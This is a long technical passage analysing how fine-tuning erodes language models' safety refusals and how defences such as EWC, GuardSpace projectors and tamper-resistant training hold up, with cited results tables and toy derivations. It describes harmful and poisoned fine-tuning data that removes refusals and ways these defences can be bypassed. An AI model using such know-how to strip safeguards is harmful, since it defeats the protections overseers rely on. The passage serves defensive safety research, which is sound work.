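They first measured each model's loss on individual texts before and after fine-tuning. Across six models, the correlation between the two sets of losses was 0.77 to 0.995 on a set of harmful requests and −0.06 to 0.55 on ordinary instructions. They also mapped the loss of Llama-3 8B over a small grid of weight changes and found that fine-tuning altered the curvature pattern by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general content.

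This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a correlation ignores any change that affects all the texts alike. If three harmful texts had losses of 2, 4 and 6 before fine-tuning and 1, 3 and 5 afterwards, the correlation would be 1, even though the model had become more likely to produce all three. The grid has a similar limitation, because it compares patterns of curvature, not levels of loss. Neither measurement locates safety in any particular weights, so "less influential regions" is an interpretation.

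The repair experiment is better evidence. Bach and colleagues took the fine-tuned model and looked for a small update that would raise the loss on harmful text without raising the loss on the customer's task:

$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

Here L_forget is the loss on harmful text, and H_retain is an approximate Hessian of the loss on the task data. Multiplying by the inverse of H_retain makes the update large in directions where the task loss is flat and small where that loss curves sharply. This uses the same quadratic approximation as EWC, but takes it around the fine-tuned weights and uses it to protect the new task.

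| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

(Share of 382 harmful requests that drew an unsafe reply, in the tests of Bach and colleagues.)

The loss on the customer's task rose by only 0.1 to 0.2, so the update probably did not teach the model to refuse from scratch. Guo and colleagues' finding that ten safety examples can restore refusals also suggests this.

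The repair is incomplete, though. When an attacker supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the repaired Llama-3.1 8B gave a harmful completion 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the unrepaired model and 47.4% for the original. Bach and colleagues tested only LoRA updates, and they expect the repair to work less well where safety and the task are entangled, as in creative writing.

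### Safety directions that are also learning directions

Instead of single weights, a penalty could protect directions in weight space, each of which combines many weights. The obvious candidates are the largest components of the difference between the weights before and after alignment. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion weights to see whether such directions are specific to safety.

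In one study, researchers fine-tuned aligned models on maths problems, harmful examples, or a mixture of the two, then kept only the part of each weight update that lay along the main alignment directions. Useful and harmful updates had about the same share of their length in these directions, although harmful updates should have concentrated there if the directions carried safety.

Changes along the alignment directions raised both maths accuracy and harmfulness more than changes along random directions did. In one test, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model was trained on a mixture that was 20% harmful. The full update raised its maths accuracy from 47% to 60% and its harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16 on a five-point scale. Keeping only the part of the update in the top half of the alignment directions gave 55% and 1.80, while keeping only the part in a random half gave 52% and 1.68.

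When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the alignment directions from the update, it was no better as a filter. Usefulness and harmfulness fell together, and usefulness fell faster than when they removed random directions. The useful and harmful updates also overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. They read this as evidence of general learning directions, along which any training changes the model's behaviour most.

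If this is right, a penalty strong enough to protect refusals along these directions would also slow learning of the customer's task, and a Fisher computed on refusals would partly reflect where the model learns easily. That fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the top safety weights are also among the most useful ones.

This argument may not extend to constraints applied from the start of training. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered updates after training had finished, when the useful and harmful parts were already mixed. Training under a constraint from the start might reach a different solution that satisfies it. They also took their candidate directions from changes in weights, and a constraint could be based on something else.

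### Protecting outputs on harmful inputs

The best case for protecting a subspace builds it from the inputs that harmful prompts produce inside the model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, call their method GuardSpace. It runs several hundred harmful prompts through the aligned model and records the input x that each layer receives. It then computes a projector P, a matrix that turns all of those inputs into zero. During LoRA fine-tuning, the layer's update BA becomes BAP, so for any recorded input

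$$(W' + BAP)\,x = W'x$$

where W′ is the frozen part of the layer. Whatever training does to A and B, the layer's output on those inputs stays the same.

If a layer has two inputs and harmful prompts use only the first, the projector blocks changes to the weights on the first input and allows any change to the weights on the second. Training on a maths prompt that uses both inputs can still change the model through the weights on the second. If harmful prompts used both inputs in varying proportions, the projector would block every change to the layer's weights.

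This avoids two weaknesses of the quadratic penalty. The guarantee doesn't rely on a Taylor expansion, so it holds however far the weights move. It also accounts for interactions, because if the first layer's output is unchanged, so is the second layer's input, and so on through the network. In practice the guarantee is approximate, because a few hundred prompts produce more input vectors than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical layer. Few directions can be completely unused, so the method presumably has to treat rarely used ones as unused.

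Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths problems mixed with increasing shares of unsafe examples. Their harmfulness score was the share of replies to unseen malicious prompts that a moderation classifier flagged.

| Share of unsafe examples | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 8.8% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.4% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
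| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The unmodified model scored 2.4%, so GuardSpace kept it about as safe as it had been. With GuardSpace, the model averaged 25.9% on the maths test, compared with 24.5% with ordinary LoRA, so the constraint did not visibly reduce performance on that task.

GuardSpace also splits each layer's weights into parts that matter for harmful prompts and parts that do not, freezes the first and initialises the adapters from the second. With this component alone, the harmfulness score after training on 10% unsafe data was 52.0%, compared with 56.0% for ordinary LoRA. Freezing the safety-relevant parts of the weights helped little because the trainable part could still cancel their effect. With the projector alone, which holds the layer's output fixed on harmful inputs, the score was 5.2%, so the projector accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

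The projector still depends on the prompts used to build it. When Zhang and colleagues used only 120 harmful prompts, the harmfulness score was 24.8%, but with more than about 220 it settled at 4% to 6%. The source of the prompts mattered less, since projectors built from three different collections, or from a mixture, all beat AsFT. For this model and these tests, a few hundred prompts seem to cover the inputs that refusals depend on, which gives some support to the idea that different refusals share most of their mechanism. A harder test would leave one kind of harm out of the projector's prompts and then measure refusals of that kind.

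## Why training drifts into sensitive directions it first avoids

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer et al., 2026) argues that training can move a model's weights along the directions that refusals depend on, even if the data's gradient is at right angles to those directions at the start. If so, a provider could check the gradient before training on a customer's data, find no overlap with those directions, and still end up with a model whose refusals have changed.

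### The argument from random updates

The case for optimism rests on the number of weights. Suppose the Fisher matrix for refusals has high curvature along d perpendicular directions and almost none along the rest. If an update of length r points in a random direction among n weights, only about d/n of its squared length falls in the sensitive directions. The expected rise in the old loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rise}] \approx \frac{r^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(F)$$

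where tr(F), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures. In a model with 8 billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, each with a curvature of 100, a random update of length 1 raises the old loss by about 0.0000006. The same length of movement along one sensitive direction raises it by 50.

Springer and colleagues prove a version of this result, then reject it as a model of fine-tuning. The result assumes that updates are random and that the Fisher stays fixed at its anchor value, and they think both assumptions fail. Their evidence includes the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, and models that stay safe for several steps and then fail quickly. They also cite Wei and colleagues' finding that a particular 3% of the weights matters far more to refusals than a random 3%. That finding doesn't count against a fixed Fisher, because we would expect it if the Fisher were concentrated.

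Explaining why the randomness assumption fails doesn't require a new theory. If the new loss slopes along a sensitive direction from the start, the weights move in that direction at a steady rate, and the old loss rises with the square of training time. The theorems cover a harder case, in which the new loss has almost no slope along that direction at first.

### Three conditions and a bent path

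The theorems describe gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Time t is then roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Let g be the gradient of the new loss at the anchor, H_new its Hessian there, F the Fisher matrix for refusals, and P the projection onto the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues define an "Alignment Instability Condition" with three parts:

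1. The Fisher is concentrated. Its values along d directions are substantial, and its values along all the others add up to at most a small number ε.
2. The new loss starts out almost flat along the sensitive directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. The curvature of the new loss turns the path towards those directions, so ‖F^{1/2} P H_new g‖ is at least some positive number γ.

The product H_new g is the acceleration of the weights. They start with velocity −g. Moving along −g changes the gradient at a rate of −H_new g, so the velocity changes at a rate of +H_new g. To second order, the displacement is

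$$\delta(t) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H_{\text{new}}\,g + O(t^3)$$

The term in t hardly enters the sensitive directions, because the new loss is almost flat there. The term in t² does enter them. Weighting the displacement by the Fisher gives a lower bound:

$$\big\|F^{1/2}P\,\delta(t)\big\| \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - c\,\varepsilon\,t - O(t^3)$$

Here c is a constant that depends on the largest Fisher value. The quadratic estimate of the rise in the old loss is half the square of the left-hand side, so once the t² term dominates, the estimate is at least about γ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues conclude that the old loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time early in training. (Their corollary multiplies this by the smallest sensitive curvature as well. Their proof doesn't, since γ already includes the Fisher.)

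Even without any bending, an update nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions can still cause forgetting. *PLATE* (2026), which proposes a way to choose the weights that fine-tuning may change, includes a proof that worst-case forgetting stays above zero when orthogonality is only approximate.

### The drift in a model with two weights

Take two weights, x and y, which both start at 0. The new loss is −x − κxy. It falls as x rises, and once x is above 0 it also falls as y rises. The old loss is ½hy², so refusals depend only on y, with curvature h. (Springer and colleagues write λ for this curvature, but here λ remains the penalty strength.)

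At the start, the new loss has a slope of −1 along x and 0 along y, so the first step doesn't touch y at all. As training continues, x ≈ t. The slope along y is then −κt, which pushes y upwards at a growing rate, and y ≈ κt²/2. The old loss is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h\,y^2 \approx \frac{h\kappa^2 t^4}{8}$$

With κ = 0.1 and h = 100, the old loss is 0.008 at t = 0.5, 0.125 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2. At t = 2, x has moved by 2 and y by only 0.2. Checking the first gradient would have revealed no problem, and a safety test at t = 0.5 would have revealed very little.

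Springer and colleagues propose that sudden safety failures come from fourth-power growth in the old loss, which is smooth but starts out flat. However, the steady push from the previous case can produce the same loss at t = 2. If the new loss had a constant slope of −0.1 along y from the start, the old loss would be 0.5 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2. Measuring the old loss at several times would distinguish the two explanations, since doubling t multiplies it by 16 under fourth-power growth and by 4 under a steady push.

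The growth rate also depends on the optimiser. In this example, the slope along y is small but always has the same sign. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so it would move y at least about as fast as x. The old loss would then grow with the square of time and pass 2.0 much sooner. Real gradients are noisy, which slows such weights down, but there is no reason to expect fourth-power growth in a run that uses Adam.

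Something similar happens in ordinary training without any old task. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses gradient descent on randomly chosen examples, where the loss curves steeply in a few directions and gently in the rest. The gradient's alignment with the steep directions first falls, then rises and stays high. This shows that an early measurement of the gradient can be misleading, but the steep directions here belong to the loss being trained on, so the result doesn't show anything about refusals.

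### Where the proof holds

The fourth-power result relies on the quadratic estimate of the old loss, whose error grows with the cube of the distance moved. That distance grows in proportion to t, so the error can be as large as a multiple of t³, which exceeds the t⁴ result when t is small enough. The proof subtracts this error and then drops it, which isn't valid in general.

A small change to the example shows that the gap is a real one. Let the old loss be ½h(y − 0.05x²)², so that the floor of its valley curves upwards and no longer runs along the x axis. The anchor is still a minimum and the Fisher at the anchor is the same, zero along x and 100 along y. All three conditions still hold, with the same γ. On the training path, x ≈ t and y ≈ 0.05t². Multiplying out the square gives

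$$50y^2 - 5x^2y + 0.125x^4 \approx (0.125 - 0.25 + 0.125)\,t^4 = 0$$

The path follows the valley floor almost exactly, and at t = 2 the old loss is only 0.0002. The quadratic estimate, which includes the first of the three terms and omits the other two, is 2.0. If the valley curved the other way, the old loss would be about 8.1.

In an appendix, Springer and colleagues consider a Fisher that changes during training. The sensitive directions may rotate as the weights move, and the fourth-power growth still holds if the drift is strong enough to outpace the rotation. The main text describes the effect of this rotation as a constant-factor and lower-order correction. But the term that rotation subtracts grows as t², just as the drift does, so it can cancel the drift entirely, as it does here. The three conditions at the anchor therefore don't guarantee the damage, which the paper describes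 as inevitable.

A June 2026 paper index contains a more cautious abstract of the same theory, apparently attached by mistake to Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. In this version, curvature "can induce" the drift and static protection "can fail". The abstract still describes the three conditions as sufficient to guarantee degradation, but that guarantee would need some further limit on how the sensitive directions turn.

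### The overlap score

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* tests the first condition and a related prediction. To examine the Fisher, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe replies from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe answers. They treated each weight matrix separately and used a random projection to compress its gradients to 4,096 numbers. In every layer, a few of the Fisher's eigenvalues (the curvatures along its own perpendicular axes) were much larger than the rest.

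A matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some concentration is guaranteed. The evidence is the steep decay within those 100, and Guo and colleagues strengthen it by comparing refusals with other data. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the total of the top 64 for refusals, against 27% for science questions. So the first condition seems to hold for these models.

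The related prediction is that a fine-tuning run does more damage the more its weight changes lie along the sensitive directions. For each matrix, the overlap score is

$$\mathrm{OS} = (R\,\Delta w)^\top F\,(R\,\Delta w)$$

where Δw is the change in the matrix's weights, written as a list, and R is the random projection. Apart from the projection and a factor of ½, this is EWC's penalty with the interactions inside each matrix kept.

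Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another language model rate how harmful their replies to 520 harmful requests were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
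| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples picked for damage | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

In Springer and colleagues' results, full fine-tuning increased harmfulness relative to the base model for all seven datasets and both models. They write that all fine-tuning did so, but LLaMA trained with LoRA on SamSum or GSM8K scored 1.10, slightly below the base model's 1.11.

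With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was high for the openly harmful data and the bad advice, and much lower for the datasets classed as benign. But it failed to single out the Alpaca examples selected to damage safety, which raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. A screening tool would be most useful for these examples, because they break safety without containing harmful content. Springer and colleagues suspect that noise from the projection or the variety in Alpaca caused the failure. The score may also have missed the maths problems, which raised Qwen3's harmfulness to 3.42 although the benign datasets had low overlap scores.

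With LoRA, the score did not track harmfulness clearly. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that a Fisher matrix computed before fine-tuning misses, and that a score without the acceleration term may be too crude for LoRA. If so, the score works least well for the most common efficient way to fine-tune.

None of this tests the fourth-power law, which would require measuring either the old loss at many points during training or γ. Springer and colleagues say the necessary curvature computation takes too much compute to be practical, although they also propose that practitioners estimate γ before training. The overlap score uses only the final displacement, so it would be the same whether the weights drifted into the sensitive directions or moved toward them from the start.

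If the curvature of the new loss bends the training path towards sensitive directions, an optimiser that seeks flat regions should do less harm. Some indirect evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained models on 100 harmless examples with one such optimiser, adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM). The attack success rate was 63.3% with ASAM against 75.4% with ordinary training in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 32.7% against 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With 5,000 examples, the benefit nearly vanished in Llama (68.5% against 71.2%) and reversed in Qwen (60.3% against 57.9%). The ASAM runs also used smaller batches, so even the gain with 100 examples may not come from ASAM alone.

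### The safe ellipsoid

A more optimistic account starts from the same quadratic. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, estimate the loss of alignment from an update δ as ½δᵀFδ and define the safe updates as those that stay within a tolerance τ:

$$\mathcal{S}_\tau = \big\{\delta : \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta \le \tau\big\}$$

This region is an ellipsoid around the anchor, narrow along sensitive directions and long along the others. Training the customer's task inside it amounts to training with a full-matrix EWC penalty, with λ just large enough to keep the weights within the tolerance. Batra and colleagues call the resulting loss of task performance the "alignment tax". They write in their abstract that the degradation equals the quadratic "exactly", but add "under standard second-order approximation", so the claim depends on whether that approximation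 holds.

They tested the prediction on LLaMA-3-8B over 30 tasks. Predicted and actual degradation agreed with an R² of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the diagonal Fisher agreed with the full one at 0.887. These results suggest that the quadratic is accurate for some range of updates. How far that range extends depends on how large the updates were and whether refusals were still mostly intact, since the quadratic failed in the margin example once they were not. The programme of ICML's July 2026 workshop, *Continual Adaptation at Scale*, lists the four researchers as speakers, so this is probably a workshop paper.

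Batra and colleagues derive a quadratic law for how alignment erodes over successive rounds of adaptation, while Springer and colleagues derive a fourth-power law. The two laws are compatible. If every round moves the weights by the same amount in the same direction, displacement grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the loss grows with the square of that number. If displacement along the sensitive directions instead grows with the square of time, the loss grows with the fourth power of time. In the two-weight example with a straight valley, the safe region for a tolerance of 0.125 is the strip where y is between −0.05 and 0.05, for any x. Plain training leaves this strip at t = 1.

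EWC's diagonal penalty replaces this ellipsoid with one whose axes lie along the individual weights. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) loosely calls the replacement a hypercube, and derives a gap in volume between the two that grows exponentially with the number of weights when they interact strongly.

Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli propose a stricter method, CertAlign, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*. It finds a region of weights in which every policy provably keeps the earlier behaviour, and confines later training to that region. The guarantee doesn't rely on a local estimate, but they demonstrated it on Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, two small reinforcement learning games whose policies are vastly smaller than a language model.

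### Drift under a penalty with a fixed Fisher

The drift theorem applies to training with no penalty, so it doesn't show that EWC fails. EWC's pull increases as soon as a sensitive weight moves, whatever moved it. In the two-weight example with a straight valley, EWC at λ = 1 adds a pull of −100y. The weight y settles where this balances the push of 0.1x, at about 0.001x. At t = 2 the old loss is 0.0002, ten thousand times smaller than without the penalty.

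A projection applied at every step would hold y at exactly 0. Springer and colleagues say that projections fail unless someone keeps updating them, but their theorem is about a path that only starts out perpendicular. For a fixed projection, or for EWC, the trouble has to come from the old loss changing shape as the weights move. The curved valley shows how:

| Valley floor of the old loss | Old loss at t = 2, no penalty | Old loss at t = 2, EWC (λ = 1) |
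|---|---|---|
| Straight: y = 0 | 2.0 | 0.0002 |
| Curving with the drift: y = 0.05x² | 0.0002 | 2.0 |
| Curving against the drift: y = −0.05x² | 8.1 | 2.0 |

EWC holds y near 0 in all three cases because the Fisher at the anchor is the same. When the valley floor curves, holding y there causes error, since by x = 2 the floor has moved 0.2 away. A larger λ doesn't help, because it would only hold y closer to 0. In the middle row, the penalty causes damage that plain training would have avoided. Plain training does better there only because the valley happens to match the drift, which is unlikely in practice, but the error of 2.0 under EWC doesn't depend on that match.

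Other theories also assume that the sensitive directions stay fixed. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) lists, as the first assumption of its forgetting bound for LoRA, that each task's gradient directions are stable during training. Its experiments also give reason for caution about orthogonality, because forgetting increased as the directions of two tasks moved further apart.

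Guo and colleagues have the most direct measurement of how much the Fisher changes in a real fine-tuning run. They computed an empirical Fisher on 100 harmful requests, with refusals as the target replies, and tracked its largest eigenvalue in each layer. Safety training had lowered that eigenvalue by a factor of about 100 across most of the network. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in the weight matrix that writes the last layer's result back into the model's running state, while it kept falling in the middle layers. In a control model trained on science questions, it rose by a factor of only 1.2 in the same matrix.

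Guo and colleagues read the rise as the cause of the fragility, since a sharper direction makes refusals more sensitive to small updates. The rise could as easily be a consequence. The empirical Fisher squares the slope of the log-probability of a refusal, and that slope grows when the model stops refusing. In the margin example, the value goes from 0.000006 at a margin of 6 to 0.25 at a margin of 0, with no change in how the margin depends on the weights. The measurements came from before and after the 100 examples, so they can't show whether the rise or the loss of refusals happened first. But lost refusals alone would not obviously explain why the last layer sharpened while the middle ones flattened.

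For EWC, the size matters more than the order. By the end of the run, an importance computed at the anchor would be about eleven times too small for the sharpest direction in that matrix and too large in the middle layers, so no single λ can correct both. Recomputing the Fisher during training would keep it current if the trainer still has refusal data. But once the model has stopped refusing some requests, a Fisher computed from its own sampled replies measures the importance of its current behavior, which includes answering those requests.

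## What changes when the new objective is hostile

In the drift examples, the new loss damaged refusals only as a side effect. Someone who wants a model without refusals can choose training data that makes this damage the goal. The sixth premise of EWC, that the new loss has good solutions near the anchor, depends on the network having spare weights, which don't help when the new task is to undo the old one.

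### Compatible and contradictory tasks

Go back to the network with two weights, an old loss of (w₁ − 1)² and an anchor at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0. EWC's penalty there is λ(w₁ − 1)², which at λ = 1 is an exact copy of the old loss, so the quadratic approximation can't be to blame for anything that goes wrong. With the harmless new loss (w₁ + w₂ − 3)², training ends at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 for every positive λ, however small, and both losses are zero. With the hostile new loss (w₁ + 1)², it ends at

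$$w_1 = \frac{\lambda - 1}{\lambda + 1}$$

At λ = 0.1 the weight ends at −0.82, and the old loss is 3.3. At λ = 9 the weight ends at 0.8, and the old loss is 0.04. A trainer who tested both strengths on the harmless task would see the same final result from each.

For refusals, the errors of the quadratic approximation add to this. In the one-weight model of a confident refusal, the margin m starts at 6 and the old loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The loss on a harmful example, where the reply complies, is log(1 + e^m). Training stops where the two slopes cancel. The table gives the model's chance of refusing at that point, assuming that harmless examples don't affect the margin.

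| What holds the margin | Only harmful examples | One example in ten harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | falls towards 0% | falls towards 0% |
| The exact old loss, λ = 1 | 50% | 91% |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 2.4% | 18% |
| EWC, λ = 34 | 50% | 99% |

Even with the exact old loss, the model refuses only half the time when that loss is weighted equally with the loss on purely harmful data. When one in ten examples is harmful, the exact loss preserves refusals fairly well, but EWC at the same strength loses most of them. Raising λ to 34 fixes that case, but at that strength EWC penalizes small, harmless changes in the margin about ten times too heavily.

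### How far a weight travels

The new loss has to push for some time before a weight gets far from its anchor. Suppose the new loss has a constant slope of size g along weight i. Each step of gradient descent moves the weight by ηg, and the penalty pulls it back by ηλF_i times its current displacement. Starting from the anchor, the displacement after T steps is

$$\delta_i(T) = \frac{g}{\lambda F_i}\Big(1 - (1 - \eta\lambda F_i)^T\Big)$$

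For g = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this gives:

| Steps | F = 1, λ = 1 | F = 0.001, λ = 1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 63 | 100 |
| No limit on steps | 0.1 | 100 | unlimited |

The weight with F = 1 never moves more than 0.1. The penalty begins to restrain a weight after roughly 1/(ηλF_i) steps, or 100 steps for this weight and 100,000 for the weight with F = 0.001. Until then, the second weight moves almost as if there were no penalty. Refusals can therefore survive a short fine-tuning run because it was short, even though the penalty contributed very little.

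A real slope changes as the weights move, and whether the data are hostile affects how. On a harmless task the slope usually fades once the model has learned the task, so the weights stop well short of these limits. In the margin model, the slope of the loss on harmful examples is 0.998 at a margin of 6 and still 0.88 at a margin of 2. It drops to 0.5 only when the model refuses half the time. So a constant slope is a decent approximation for as long as most refusals survive. (Using Adam changes how fast the weights move but not the points where the slopes cancel.)

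### The worst direction

We can measure how badly a penalty can underestimate the damage by looking for the displacement with the most damage per unit of penalty. Let F̂ be the matrix the penalty uses, which for EWC is the diagonal Fisher, and H the true curvature of the old loss. The worst-case ratio is

$$R = \max_{\delta \neq 0}\; \frac{\delta^\top H\,\delta}{\delta^\top \hat F\,\delta}$$

For the thousand weights that matter only through their sum, R is 1,000, and the ratio reaches that value when all the weights move by the same amount. The ratio averages 1 over random directions, and it would exceed 10 in only one or two directions in a thousand.

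If F̂ has the right diagonal and leaves out only the interactions, R is between 1 and the number of weights. If F̂ gives zero importance to a weight that affects refusals, for instance because the sample lacked the relevant requests, R is infinite. R uses the curvature at the anchor, so it doesn't include errors that arise farther from it. In the margin example, R is 1 and the penalty is still far too small.

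The worst direction would matter less if training rarely found it. If the new loss has a constant gradient **g**, now a list with one slope per weight, EWC training comes to rest at

$$\delta = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\hat F^{-1}\mathbf{g}$$

Suppose refusals depend on the weight changes only through a single weighted sum, v₁δ₁ + v₂δ₂ + …, so that H = vvᵀ. Harmful examples teach the model to answer where it used to refuse, so their gradient pushes on the same sum and **g** is a multiple of v. The resting point is then a multiple of F̂⁻¹v, which is the displacement that maximises the ratio. This happens even if whoever chose the data knows nothing about the penalty, because gradient descent finds the change that lowers the new loss with the least penalty, and with this data that change also does the most damage for its penalty.

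Real refusals surely depend on more than one combination of weights, so a model with only one won't match them exactly. But it does explain why success on harmless tasks is weak evidence of robustness. There is no particular reason for fine-tuning on a harmless task to move the weights in the worst direction, though the results on benign fine-tuning show that the direction isn't random either.

### Hostile data against EWC and SI

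Researchers tested EWC against hostile training data on small image classifiers before anyone tried it on refusals. Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, called continual-learning methods "adversary agnostic", meaning that their designers had not considered malicious data. They reported that an attacker who controlled about 1% of the later training data could compromise EWC, online EWC and SI. Their attacker mislabelled images that carried a faint mark, and the trained network then misclassified marked images from an earlier task. The attacker must therefore be able to mark the test images too, which makes the attack closer to planting a false rule than to erasing a skill. Umer and Polikar point out that these methods also help the attacker, because they help the network retain the false rule.

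Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) report a more direct test in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*. They trained a network on five permuted-digit tasks in a row, using EWC or SI. They made small changes to the fifth task's images, leaving the labels correct, to lower accuracy on one earlier task without affecting the others.

| Training | Task 1 accuracy | Task 5 accuracy |
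|---|---|---|
| No penalty, clean data | 80.6% | 95.2% |
| EWC, clean data | 90.3% | 97.0% |
| EWC, random noise added | 86.6% | 96.2% |
| EWC, hostile changes | 60.1% | 96.2% |
| SI, clean data | 91.0% | 97.2% |
| SI, random noise added | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| SI, hostile changes | 51.9% | 95.9% |

(Accuracy after training on all five tasks.)

With EWC or SI, training on hostile data lowered accuracy on the first task well below its level after training on clean data with no penalty. Random noise did little or no harm, as expected from the averages above. The new task's accuracy barely changed, so a trainer with no data from the earlier tasks would not have noticed the damage. Han and colleagues didn't run the hostile data without a penalty, so their results don't show how much damage EWC and SI prevented.

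The labels in this experiment were correct, and the clean version of task 5 clearly had a solution compatible with task 1. So even when a task has a good solution near the anchor, a small change to the examples can lead training somewhere else. This is a stronger objection to the sixth premise than an openly contradictory task would be.

The attacker had the data from every earlier task and the network as it stood before the fifth task. A customer of a hosted language model usually has neither. The attack also had less effect on a harder benchmark, which splits the digits into pairs. With clean data, EWC kept only 43% accuracy on the first pair, so there was little accuracy left to lose, and hostile data lowered it to 38%.

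Alssum and colleagues describe safety alignment and harmful content as contradictory objectives for language models, but they tested EWC only on harmless data. EWC reduced the models' usefulness too much in those tests, so they tested three other methods on poisoned data.

### A stiffer penalty and its price

A provider can respond by raising λ, but this slows all learning and can make training unstable. The factor 1 − ηλF_i in the displacement formula has to stay between −1 and 1, or the weight overshoots its anchor by more at every step. With η = 0.01, a weight with F = 1 becomes unstable once λ passes 200, so a larger λ requires a lower learning rate.

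The alternative is a uniform floor, a constant f added to every weight's importance:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (F_i + f)\,\delta_i^2$$

Huszár's version of EWC already contains such a constant, though not as a defence. With g = 0.1 and λ = 1, adding a constant of 0.1 to F reduces the most the loose weight in the table above can move from 100 to 0.99. For the weight with F = 1, the limit only falls from 0.1 to 0.09. The constant therefore mainly restricts the loose weights, whereas a larger λ multiplies the penalty on every weight.

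The effect on the thousand-weight example shows what each remedy costs:

| Penalty | Damage ÷ penalty, worst direction | Damage ÷ penalty, average random direction |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, λ = 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| EWC, λ = 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| EWC, λ = 1, floor of 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.0099 |

With the floor, the penalty still underestimates the damage from the worst move about tenfold, and it now overestimates the damage from an ordinary move about a hundredfold. If a customer's task needs to move a weight with F = 0.001 by 5, the penalty rises from 0.0125 to 1.26. Continual learning depends on moving weights the old task doesn't need, and a floor discourages that movement. As the floor grows very large, EWC approaches the equal-stiffness penalty that left the 2016 digit network unable to learn its second task properly.

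Distances that Chen and colleagues measured on Qwen2.5-7B suggest that a floor would not work well for a language model. One pass over harmless Alpaca data moved the weights about 44 times as far as their run on harmful examples did. A floor restricts only distance, and a limit tight enough to shorten the harmful run would have stopped the harmless one almost as soon as it began.

### Leaving the penalty out

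Someone who downloads open weights can set λ to zero. The displacement formula then reduces to ηgT for every weight, regardless of its importance. Better Fisher estimates and a higher floor make no difference, because they only change the penalty, which is not stored in the weights.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *TamperBench* that only changes the developer makes before release can protect open weights, because repairs made after fine-tuning also require control over the fine-tuning process.

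### Training against simulated attacks

One way to build protection into the weights is to assume from the start that later training will be hostile. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method TAR, for tampering attack resistance. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then repeats a loop. In each round the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, for 64 steps, and measures how safe the copy still is. The developer then adjusts the original so that an attacked copy would be safer. The objective is

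$$\min_\theta\; c_1\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(A(\theta))\big] + c_2\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

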